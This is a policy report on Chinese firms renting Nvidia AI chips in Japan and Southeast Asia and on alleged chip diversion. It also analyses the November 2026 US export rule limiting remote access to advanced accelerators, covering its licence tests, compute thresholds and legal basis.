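The company that owns a rented cluster seldom decides what it computes. Control of a cluster has four parts, and different companies can hold them:

- Owning the chips means being able to sell them, pledge them to a lender and choose the next tenant when a contract ends.
- Running the cluster means creating the accounts, scheduling the work and replacing broken parts. The company that does this can see how busy the chips are, but not necessarily what a tenant is training on them.
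- Using most of the capacity means choosing which models to train or run, and keeping the results.
- Being able to stop the work takes several forms. The company that runs the cluster can lock a tenant out, the data centre operator can cut the power or evict the owner of the servers, and a lender can seize the chips if the owner stops paying.

TikTok could own, run and use its servers in Thailand, and depend on other companies only for the data halls. A company that rents chips normally only gets to use them. That may be all it needs, because a trained model is a set of files that the company can copy to another country in hours.

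### Datasection and Tencent in Osaka

Datasection moved from marketing services into AI infrastructure in 2024, according to Benzinga (2025). In July 2025 it agreed to pay US$272 million for 5,000 Nvidia B200 chips for a data centre in the Osaka area. A three-year contract worth US$406 million supported the purchase, according to an article on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. Datasection described the customer only as one of the world's largest cloud companies.

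The contract helps explain how a newcomer could afford the chips. Two years of rent would repay their price, leaving about US$134 million to cover three years of power, space, staff and interest, plus any profit. The 5,000 chips are equivalent to about 12,500 H100e, nearly as much as SoftBank's existing clusters.

Barron's and the Financial Times both identified the customer as Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, citing unnamed people. Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, answered, "I don't say yes; I don't say no", according to Asianet Newsable. An anonymous website, techdatorom (2025), reports that there is an intermediary between the two companies. This is weak evidence, but if it is right, Datasection's contract may not name Tencent, and an official who read only the contract might not learn who was using the chips. Datasection itself must have had a good idea who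 the customer was, since it could describe the customer's size.

Press reports, including Wccftech's, often put Tencent's contracts with Datasection at more than US$1.2 billion. Only a third of that is for Japan, and the other US$800 million is for a site in Sydney, where Datasection planned to spend US$521 million on its first 10,000 B300s.

Tencent's use of Nvidia Blackwell chips through a Japanese cloud service was lawful. The OECD's *Tencent Circumvents US Export Controls to Access Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes it as a regulatory loophole, not a violation. A Japanese company needed no licence to buy the chips for use in Japan, and the American rules did not yet cover remote access. According to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*, an Nvidia spokesperson said the rules "by design" let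 approved firms build clouds outside controlled countries.

Datasection owns the chips and operates the data centre. It also has its own cluster-management software, TAIZA, according to DigiTimes, so it probably schedules Tencent's work too. It could lock Tencent out in minutes, but it would lose the income that pays for the chips. It would presumably do so only under legal pressure, which the November 2026 rule may now create. Datasection was still expanding in Japan before the rule. In July 2026 it began to receive B300 servers from the Taiwanese manufacturer Compal for a site that had yet to open, according to Telecompaper. It is unclear who will use them.

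### Indosat and INF Tech in Jakarta

The Wall Street Journal traced Indosat's Blackwell chips from California to Jakarta in a November 2025 report. Nvidia sold them to Aivres, a Silicon Valley company that builds AI servers. Aivres sold Indosat 32 Nvidia GB200 racks of 72 GPUs each, about 2,300 chips in total, for around US$100 million, according to PC Gamer. The user of the chips was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care.

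Inspur, China's largest server maker, owns a third of Aivres's parent company. The United States put Inspur on its Entity List in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers and added six Inspur subsidiaries in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*. Aivres is an American company and could keep working with Nvidia.

According to Fudzilla, Indosat bought the Jakarta racks in mid-2024 only after Aivres had found a customer for them, the Chinese company INF Tech. Indosat owned the servers but bought them to meet INF Tech's demand. The tenant also seems to have come first in Osaka.

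The servers were in Jakarta, and INF Tech used them remotely without ever taking delivery of a chip. Lawyers considered this remote use legal, according to Tom's Hardware. Indosat's location did not trigger a licence requirement at the time. PC Gamer wrote that the chips "made their way to China", which confuses renting with diversion.

The racks have less than 1% of the computing power needed to reach the frontier-class threshold. That would be plenty for specialised models in finance or medicine, but far too little to match the largest American developers.

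Nvidia's *Indonesia on Track to Achieve Sovereign AI Goals* gives the Indonesian public a different account of Indosat's chips. It describes a planned national centre with Blackwell GPUs, the same generation as the GB200, and quotes an Indosat executive who hopes to make Indonesians "creators and innovators". These may not be the GPUs that INF Tech rented. If they are, Indosat could still offer them to Indonesian customers after the rental ends, though they will be old by then.

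Either Indosat or the building's operator could stop INF Tech's work. If the racks are in a hall that BDx Indonesia now runs, an American-backed company controls their power supply.

### Oracle's lease to Tencent

Tencent's largest overseas lease is with Oracle, an American company. In 2026 Tencent agreed to rent about 100,000 advanced chips at several data centres in Southeast Asia for five years. The lease costs about US$7 billion, of which Tencent would pay around 30%, or US$2.1 billion, in advance. These figures come from the Financial Times, as reported in Reuters' *China’s Tencent leases 100,000 chips from Oracle to accelerate AI push* (2026), and Reuters could not verify them.

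Oracle's Batam site may be part of the deal, but its 84,000 H100e equal only about 35,000 B200 and B300 chips. At least two-thirds of the deal's chips must therefore be elsewhere, most likely in Malaysia.

The table compares the four contracts. The hourly price is calculated assuming that the tenant pays for every chip for every hour of the contract, and the Sydney row is calculated assuming that the contract covers only the first 10,000 chips.

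| Site | Owner of the chips | Reported main user | Chips | Contract | Price per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osaka | Datasection | Tencent | 5,000 | US$406 million, 3 years | US$3.09 |
| Sydney | Datasection | Tencent | 10,000 | US$800 million, 3 years | US$3.04 |
| Jakarta | Indosat | INF Tech | 2,300 | Not published | – |
| Oracle's sites in Southeast Asia | Oracle | Tencent | 100,000 | US$7 billion, 5 years | US$1.60 |

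Oracle's price is about half Datasection's. A customer that takes 100,000 chips and pays billions in advance can expect a discount, and the order may include older chips or ones that Oracle delivers late in the five-year period.

Because Oracle is an American company, the United States government can give it orders directly, whereas the government's main hold over Datasection or Indosat is the threat of cutting off future supplies. Tencent can use the chips in either case, but Washington could end the Oracle lease more quickly.

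### Megaspeed and the charge of diversion

Rented chips in Osaka or Jakarta stay in place, and their owner can still shut the tenant out. Diversion moves chips to a user or country that BIS has not authorised. If a server reaches an unauthorised data centre in China, the people holding it can own, run and use it, and nobody outside China can easily switch it off.

The most prominent allegation of diversion is that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based GPU cloud spun off from the Chinese gaming company 7Road, sent chips to China. Megaspeed bought about US$4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed*. The rentals themselves did not breach the controls. At Epoch AI's rate for servers and networking, US$4.6 billion would equip about 177 MW, nearly two and a half times the capacity of Oracle's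 site in Batam.

American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and the next month Nvidia stopped supplying the company. The Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation but has not charged Megaspeed. The company denies wrongdoing, says that it complies with export controls and has hired outside lawyers to run an internal investigation.

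BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, seventeen months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were, or would become, involved in diversion, which is a much lower standard than proof that diversion took place.

The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates* names all seven:

- Megaspeed itself and Apex Enterprise Solutions are in Singapore. Apex belongs to Alibaba, which called its listing "erroneous" and said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips.
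- Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary, and MSFusion are in Malaysia.
- Megaspeed (Thailand) is in Bangkok, according to udn.
- Swiftdata and PT Megaspeed International complete the list. "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian company, although press reports place all seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

A Commerce official said the other six all had some link to Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

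The companies already needed a licence for advanced chips, because the November 2026 rule covers the countries they are in, but BIS will now presume that it should refuse one. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts that the listing adds even that. BIS left out a footnote that it normally uses to extend a listing to chips made abroad with American technology, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. BIS replied that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* agrees with BIS about the most advanced chips, which matter most for AI.

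None of this takes away the equipment that Megaspeed already owns, but data centre operators can refuse to house it. Bridge Data Centres removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian sites, according to the Russian tech site ServerNews. Malaysia's trade ministry said after the listing that it would tell data centres not to host or serve any of the seven companies. But eviction forces Megaspeed to move the servers elsewhere, which could make the chips harder to trace.

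Public evidence of diversion is suggestive but incomplete. Two sets of Chinese loan records list AI servers at a Shanghai data centre with ties to Megaspeed and to Alice Huang, who used to control it. In the first set, a company offered an Nvidia GB300 rack as security for a loan of 96 million yuan (US$14 million), according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Bloomberg's reporters matched the rack's serial number to a machine made by Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company. Shipping such a rack to China without an American licence has never been legal, but how this one got there is unclear.

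The second set is larger. The Standard's *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 million in AI servers in China* (2026), a Reuters report, counts up to 764 servers and modules, much of the equipment listed at the same data centre. This set is weaker evidence because the records do not show whether the machines contained prohibited chips or when they entered China. Tencent, whose name is associated with the project, says it never owned or operated the data centre and has had no commercial relationship with Megaspeed.

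An Indonesian official claimed that much of Megaspeed's hardware went to Indonesia and then on to China. This is hard to reconcile with reports that Alibaba rented much of it, since a server in China could not also have been rented to Alibaba elsewhere. Both accounts could be partly true, because US$4.6 billion could buy many servers, but confirming this would require an inventory.

Diversion extends well beyond Megaspeed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had sent China between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's total. Indictments and investigative reports account for nearly 300,000, and Epoch extrapolates the rest on the reasonable assumption that much smuggling goes undetected.

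### How much computing China rents abroad

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by year-end Southeast Asia would host about 75% of the AI computing that China uses abroad, according to The Thaiger. The institute's wider estimate adds up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies reach through foreign clouds. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, citing the South China Morning Post, gives the results:

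| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| China's total computing, H100e | 4.6 million | 8.8 million |
| Rented through foreign clouds, H100e | 1 million | 2.8 million |
| Rented share of the total | 22% | 32% |

If the 75% applies to the 1 million rented this year, Chinese tenants would be using about 750,000 H100e in Southeast Asia, more than the total capacity of DayOne's Nusajaya campus and Oracle's Batam site (668,000 H100e). The figure is still possible because Tencent's lease from Oracle alone would supply about 250,000 H100e if the chips are Blackwells, and Epoch's list of sites is incomplete.

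The 75% figure rests largely on guesswork about where rented computing is located, because cloud contracts are private and a provider such as Oracle can serve one tenant from several countries. The total is also very uncertain. The post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a possible range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e and mainly concludes that nobody knows the true number. If the real total were 3 million, most of the additional computing might be in the United States or Europe, which would make Southeast Asia's share much lower.

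The forecast also predates the November 2026 rule, which could reduce the region's share by discouraging new rentals there. In the same report, the institute urged Washington to tighten limits on China's access to foreign clouds, and a high figure supports that case. The estimate could still be right, but this position is a reason to want an independent one.

The 75% figure also isn't specific to Indonesia or Thailand. Malaysia has the region's largest known AI site and probably accounts for most of the total. Japan would be in the remaining quarter, about 250,000 H100e, with every other country outside the region. Datasection's Osaka cluster would be about 5% of that quarter.

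### Does renting help or harm American aims?

Supporters of renting argue that it keeps Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers. Nvidia's spokesperson called winning the business of foreign clouds "critical to maintain American technology leadership". If Tencent rents Nvidia chips, its engineers write software for them, and part of its rent pays for more Nvidia chips. The chips also stay outside China, with owners over whom the United States has some influence.

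Chinese chipmakers cannot easily replace Nvidia. Even if Huawei makes two million AI chips in 2026, which the Council on Foreign Relations considers a very aggressive assumption, they would provide only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's output. That share would fall to 2% in 2027 even if Huawei doubled its production.

Opponents reply that a rented chip trains a model as well as one in Beijing. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, argues that they have stayed close to American ones partly by exploiting loopholes in the controls, and also through talent and by copying American models' outputs. The Institute for Progress adds that selling American chips to China would not displace Chinese ones, because Beijing can require its companies and agencies to buy domestic chips. This argument is about sales but also applies to renting, since each rented Nvidia chip adds to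 China's total if Huawei can sell every chip it makes.

Estimates of how much renting adds differ widely. By the institute's figures, the 1 million H100e that China rents this year give it 28% more computing power than it would otherwise have. Analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk also estimated about 1 million, but thought this would raise China's access by at least 80%, because they assumed that it had far fewer chips of its own. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot settle such questions until cloud companies have to check who their customers are.

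Both sides of this argument rely on the weakness of China's chipmakers, which makes renting more valuable to Chinese companies and a cut-off more painful. Their dependence is useful to the United States only if it is willing to cut them off, and the effect would depend on what they use the chips for. A cut-off would immediately hurt a company that runs a chatbot on rented chips, but one that has finished training a model already has the files, and the chips' owner cannot take them back. Renting therefore gives the United States leverage over Chinese AI services but much less over what Chinese developers have already learned to build.

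American policy has not followed either side consistently. The government approved the shipment of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. Those chips are less powerful than the Blackwells that Tencent rents, but once they are in China, no foreign owner can switch them off. The November 2026 rule also leaves Chinese companies free to lease data centres in the United States, which The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* lists as one of the rule's loopholes. If Washington wants to keep Chinese computing where it can stop it, that loophole may be less of a mistake than it looks, because American officials have far more power over a data centre in Texas than over one in Osaka or Batam.

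## How United States export rules reach chips already abroad

An advanced accelerator in Bangkok or Osaka can need an American licence because of where it is, who bought it or who uses it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies a separate test for each:

- The destination test depends on the country the chip is going to. If that country is on BIS's list, the shipment needs a licence, with a few exceptions for favoured buyers.
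- The parent test depends on the buyer. If the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, the shipment needs a licence wherever it is going.
- The use test depends on what the data centre does with the chip. If it supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies from those same countries, the chip needs a licence even though someone else owns it.

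The destination and parent tests apply when a chip moves or changes hands, while the use test can also apply to a chip that has stayed in the same rack for years.

### How BIS added the tests

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a licence for advanced accelerators sent to China. The same package restricted certain end uses, including supercomputers, according to the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), so the controls have included a narrow use test alongside the destination test from the start.

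A stricter rule took effect in mid-November 2023. It kept the requirement for all of China, according to the National Law Review (2023), and extended it to dozens of other countries, including much of the Middle East and Central Asia. It also introduced the parent test; until then, a Chinese group could buy the chips through a subsidiary in Singapore or Thailand.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, would have applied the destination test worldwide. The rule, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), combined a wider licence requirement with exceptions for lower-risk buyers and added a control on the weights of some advanced AI models. Companies generally had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Days before that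 date, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. In practice the destination list went back to its 2023 version, which did not include Indonesia or Thailand.

The parent test stayed in place through these changes. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance on Chinese groups' subsidiaries abroad, which the test had covered since 2023. Most lawyers thought that neither test covered a Chinese tenant who only used the chips remotely, so rented computing remained the gap.

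BIS announced a rule to close the gap on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. It added five countries to the destination list, created a general use test for data centres and formally deleted most of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's own announcement, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. An agency rarely credits its own rule to others, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes the phrase as a sign that the government was split over issuing it. (The rule also calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, following an executive order. The chips are the same ones.)

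### Licences for Indonesia and Thailand

Section 742.6 of the export regulations now requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced accelerators to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in those countries as the reason. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries.

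Re-exporting means shipping from one foreign country to another, for example from Japan to Thailand. An "in-country" transfer is a change of user or use inside one foreign country, and it is the part of the section that covers chips already there. A Thai company can go on using the accelerators it had on 19 November, because keeping a chip is not a transfer, but it needs a US licence to sell them to another company in Bangkok. A lender that seizes the chips and sells them presumably needs one too. Shipments already on their way on 19 November fall under the old rules if they arrive within 30 days, by 19 December.

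BIS reviews applications case by case, considering the effect on American security and foreign policy, how well the host country's export controls work, and how closely that country cooperates with BIS on enforcement. A weak Indonesian customs service can therefore hurt an applicant in Jakarta even if the applicant follows all the rules.

Companies whose ultimate parent is American don't need this licence, as long as the supplier files monthly reports. Each report is due by the first business day of the following month, according to the National Law Review (2026), and must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The reports will give BIS a running list of the accelerators that Amazon, Microsoft and Google bring into Thailand and Indonesia from now on, which the Thai and Indonesian governments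 don't have.

The wording does not settle whether the exclusion covers foreign GPU clouds with American tenants. The exclusion applies if the "ultimate consignee or end user" is American. If Zankore, Indosat's new computing venture, bought GB300s to rent to financial technology firms in the United States, it would receive the chips, but its tenants would arguably be the end users. BIS supports that reading elsewhere in the rule, where it calls a Chinese tenant a "remote end user". But its summary limits the exclusion to semiconductors "destined to" American companies, which better describes a firm that takes delivery of chips than one that uses them remotely. A supplier would be rash to ship without asking BIS first.

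In the rule, BIS also warns governments that it will monitor countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export control system. Japan, which now has a favourable status, has the most to lose from a downgrade.

Another part of the rule concerns Chinese companies that design chips and have foreign factories make them. Chip factories and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres, and BIS has removed some of the ways to rebut that presumption. The stricter treatment depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is, and it also covers designers in the five new countries. A Thai or Indonesian designer may therefore need BIS's approval before a foreign factory can make its most advanced chips.

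### The limit on renting

Section 744.24, the new use test, applies everywhere outside the United States, including Japan. A supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that advanced accelerators are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. There are 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and Cambodia, and Hong Kong counts as part of China. The examples below concern Chinese companies, but the rule applies equally to companies from the other places it covers.

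BIS doesn't convert 12 million TPP into chips. Dividing it by the TPP of each chip gives the answer. Before rounding, the H100's TPP is 15,832, so:

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 757.96$$

A data centre passes the limit with its 758th H100, or its 95th eight-chip server. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gets the same result and gives TPP figures for newer chips. The table adds an estimate for Nvidia's Rubin, which began shipping in 2026, and the IT load each group of chips would need.

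| Accelerator | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass the limit | IT load |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 1.0 MW |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 0.7 MW |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 0.5 MW |
| Rubin | About 140,000 | 86 | 0.3 MW |

The B300's TPP is 3.4 times the H100's, but Epoch AI counts the chip as only 2.5 H100e because it compares chips at 8 bits. The B300's TPP is highest at 4 bits, where the chip does about 13,500 trillion operations a second.

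The Rubin figure comes from the 8.8 H100e implied by one of Epoch's projections. At that value, one rack of 72 Rubins has about 10 million TPP, which is under the limit, and a second rack would exceed it. Nvidia also advertises a higher speed for running finished models, 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second. If BIS used that speed, each chip's TPP would be 200,000 and a single rack would exceed the limit.

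The new limit is about a thousandth of the 750,000 H100e that counts as frontier-class compute today. KDDI's 48 MW site in Sakai could exceed it by renting out B300s that use about 1% of the site's power. By comparison, the AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, and BIS's guidance of May 2025 directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 MW.

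BIS says it wants to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips. The limit of 758 H100s is much lower than that purpose alone would require, because nobody could train a frontier model on that many in a reasonable time. But a low limit is harder to evade by splitting rentals among several clouds. If the limit were 50,000 chips, a Chinese developer could rent 49,000 from each cloud and do serious work on each group. Groups of 700 chips are of little use for training a large model, but they can still run a finished one, since each group can answer different customers.

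It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together. WilmerHale describes BIS as counting the access that covered companies, in the plural, receive at a data centre. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a limit on computing supplied to "a" company from a restricted country. Ten Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would exceed the limit on WilmerHale's account but not on Katten's, so a cautious operator would count all its Chinese customers together.

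#### Linked data centres

An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's computing over several buildings. The 12 million limit applies to a single site or to "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. The link can be purely digital. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

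The definition suits a cloud company that manages all its sites through one system, but it works less well when the tenant links the sites itself. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of two unrelated clouds, one in Osaka and one in Bangkok, and divide its users' queries between them with its own software. Neither cloud would necessarily know that the company was also renting from the other.

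#### Indirect access

The limit also applies to computing rented through a middleman, because it covers computing supplied "to or for" a Chinese company, directly or indirectly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS's explanation of the limit covers supplying a customer from another country that trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in the training or provides models to it.

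If a Thai start-up with Thai owners rents 1,000 H100s in Bangkok to build a translation model for a Chinese bank, the GPU cloud is over the limit even though its customer is Thai. The phrase "providing SI models to" goes further. It seems to cover a Japanese developer that trains a model for its own purposes and later licenses it to a factory owner in Shenzhen, although the cloud company that rented out the chips would have had no reason to ask about such a license. BIS may not enforce the phrase that literally.

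#### Later changes of use

BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer. If a cloud in Osaka has only Japanese tenants in January and takes on a large Chinese one in June, the change in June needs a licence, although the chips haven't moved. Whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the data centre operator or another company, must get the licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips.

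To extend this along the supply chain, anyone who supplies chips without a licence from 19 November must tell the recipient that a later change to the restricted use will need BIS's authorisation. This applies even if the chips are built into a foreign-made server. BIS normally ignores small amounts of American content in foreign products, but a supplier that knows of a prohibited use can't rely on that allowance here.

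WilmerHale reads the requirement as covering anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, which clearly includes a GPU cloud. A company that only leases out space and power is a harder case, because it does not possess its tenants' servers in the ordinary sense and may not know who uses them, yet the rule names the data centre's operator. Thai landlords such as True IDC will probably want contracts that let them ask tenants who uses the servers.

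#### The duty to check customers

"Knowledge" includes awareness that a prohibited use is highly probable, so a supplier can't simply avoid asking. To show that it lacked knowledge, it must obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks, which must cover whether persons from the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any customer. If the data centre refuses or can't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

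In practice, a server maker selling to a GPU cloud in Jakarta needs to see the cloud's customer list, or at least the results of its customer checks. The cloud must know who owns its tenants and, because tenants' customers may use the chips indirectly, something about those customers too. BIS can also notify a company in writing that particular shipments need a licence, and the company then cannot claim it did not know.

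Suppliers can check who owns a tenant more easily than how it uses the chips. A registry search may show that a Malaysian tenant belongs to a Chinese group, but it won't show what the tenant's software is doing, so the supplier depends largely on what the customer tells it.

#### Recommender systems

The limit does not apply if the data centre supplies the computing power only for "commercial recommender systems" and the supplier files a report with BIS. These systems choose the next video in a feed or suggest products in an online shop. BIS reasons that they don't pose the same national security threat.

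The definition covers only systems "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. According to A&O Shearman, it excludes anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software. A cluster used both to rank videos and to write captions for them does not qualify.

#### Ninety days for existing suppliers

A data centre that was supplying a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies before 19 November must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. If it misses the deadline, it may "face future export restrictions".

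The rule does not define "significant volume", though A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to expect the 12 million TPP limit to apply. BIS's text requires the data centre to have obtained the licence by the end of the 90 days, although A&O Shearman describes that period as a window for applying. BIS's general time limit for resolving an application or referring it to the President is also 90 days, so a company that applied in December has no assurance of an answer in time.

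Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says the rule leaves open important questions about which arrangements qualify. For example, a contract signed in October for servers that arrive in March is hard to describe as an existing service. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, but companies must comply in the meantime.

### The older control, reread

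BIS has also used the November 2026 rule to reinterpret the parent test. Since 2023, section 744.23 has required a licence for shipments of advanced accelerators "for an entity" whose ultimate parent is in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. BIS now maintains that this has always included chips for someone else's data centre if a Chinese company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than 50% of the total computing power. Most people had thought the requirement covered only chips that the entity itself bought or received. BIS invites companies that broke the requirement to report themselves.

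If BIS is right, some rentals that lawyers and journalists called legal in 2025 needed a licence from the start. The National Law Review's article notes that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention computing delivered as a service. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "significant but contestable".

BIS's new reading could also lead to tougher licensing decisions. BIS reviews licence applications under section 744.24 case by case, but it presumes refusal for most transactions involving companies from the restricted countries. If a Chinese tenant uses 60% of a site, BIS could argue that the chips are for that tenant and presume refusal.

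### Five cases

The table applies the tests to five typical arrangements. "Licence" means that the arrangement needs one.

| Arrangement | Destination test | Parent test | Use test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon brings chips to its own site in Thailand | Excluded, with monthly reports | No licence | Licence if Chinese tenants exceed the limit |
| An Indonesian telecoms company buys chips for local customers | Licence | No licence, unless its owners complicate matters | No licence |
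| A Japanese company buys chips for its site in Bangkok | Licence | No licence | Depends on its tenants |
| An Osaka cloud rents 5,000 B200s to Tencent | No licence | Disputed | Licence |
| TikTok runs a recommender on a foreign cloud's chips | Depends on the country | Disputed if TikTok is the main user | Excluded, with a report |

Amazon has the easiest position of any large buyer in Thailand, but its exclusion covers only the destination test. The use test has no exception for American companies. Likewise, Oracle can import more accelerators to Batam without a licence, but if Tencent uses more than 12 million TPP there, the lease needs one.

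An Indonesian telecoms company needs a licence even if its customers are local, because the destination test doesn't depend on who the customers are. Local customers should help its application, since BIS can see that the chips are for Indonesian banks or hospitals, and the company will have to show how it checks its customers. Indosat's case is more complicated because CK Hutchison, one of the two companies that control it, is based in Hong Kong. Holland & Knight reads the know-your-customer duty as covering control as well as ownership, so a careful supplier may ask BIS whether a joint venture can have two ultimate parents.

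A Japanese company in Bangkok gets no benefit from its nationality, because the exclusion covers only companies with American parents and the chips are going to Thailand. Buying them in Japan first doesn't help, because sending them on to Bangkok is a re-export. Datasection needs a licence for the GPU servers it plans to install in Thailand if they contain advanced accelerators and were not already there or on their way on 19 November. Telehouse, which sells space and network connections, doesn't need a licence to rent out a rack, but a tenant who fills the rack with advanced chips needs one.

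The Osaka rental is the clearest case under the new rule. Datasection is Japanese and its Osaka chips are in Japan, so neither the buyer nor the destination makes a licence necessary. But 5,000 B200s have a combined TPP of 180 million, 15 times the limit, and Tencent is headquartered in China. If Tencent is the tenant, even through an intermediary, Datasection needs a licence by 17 February to continue the rental.

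BIS's view of past shipments is also a problem for Datasection. Tencent seems to use nearly all of that cluster, so by the 50% standard the original shipment would have needed a licence too. This may depend on whether "data center" means Datasection's cluster or the whole building, where other companies may also have servers.

TikTok's case depends on who owns the chips. If it buys accelerators for its own servers in Thailand, it needs a licence under both the destination and parent tests, and the recommender exclusion does not help because it covers only the use test. If TikTok rents chips that a Japanese cloud provider already has in Osaka, and uses them only to rank videos, the provider files a report and needs no licence under section 744.24. It is doubtful that the exclusion also protects the provider from BIS's 50% reading of the older control, because BIS wrote the exclusion into a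 different section.

The exclusion is hard to enforce because TikTok also offers effects, translated captions and advertising tools that generate new material. TikTok would have to run these elsewhere, and the cloud company has few ways to check that it did.

### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS controls goods, software and technology that cross borders. Renting out a computer is a service, and BIS used to advise that supplying computing capacity fell outside its regulations because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. Cloud companies relied on that advice for years.

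According to WilmerHale, BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that Congress has described as expanding the agency's authority to restrict remote access to technologies such as AI chips. That support makes it harder for BIS to argue that it already had this authority. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. The bill has not become law and will lapse unless it is enacted before the present Congress ends in early January 2027.

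BIS wrote section 744.24 so that it mostly requires a licence for the hardware, with the rental as the reason. Export controls have long worked that way. A machine tool may need a licence to go to a missile factory but not to a car factory, and this is not usually seen as regulating the service of making missiles. By that reasoning, the rule has a strong legal basis when someone ships new chips to a data centre that already serves Tencent.

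The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a weaker legal case for controlling chips that are already abroad. If a cloud provider in Osaka replaces a Japanese tenant with a Chinese one, the servers keep the same owner and do the same kind of work. To control the change, BIS has to argue that a new tenant is a new end use, and that the chips have therefore been transferred. It can make this argument because its regulations already count a change of end use within one country as a transfer. But doing so comes close to regulating the cloud service itself.

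The 90-day provision is the hardest to defend. A data centre that has served the same Chinese customer since 2025 has not exported anything or changed what it does. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't specify which prohibition the required licence would lift. BIS may be acknowledging this problem when it threatens "future export restrictions". BIS may be unable to punish the existing service, but it can refuse licences for new chips or put the company on the Entity List.

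That threat makes the legal dispute less important in practice, because a GPU cloud that won its case but lost its supply of Nvidia chips would gain little. A lawsuit would also be difficult, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's export control functions from the statute that companies normally use to challenge American regulations. Narrower constitutional or jurisdictional claims remain possible, and a company accused of a violation could raise the issue in its defence.

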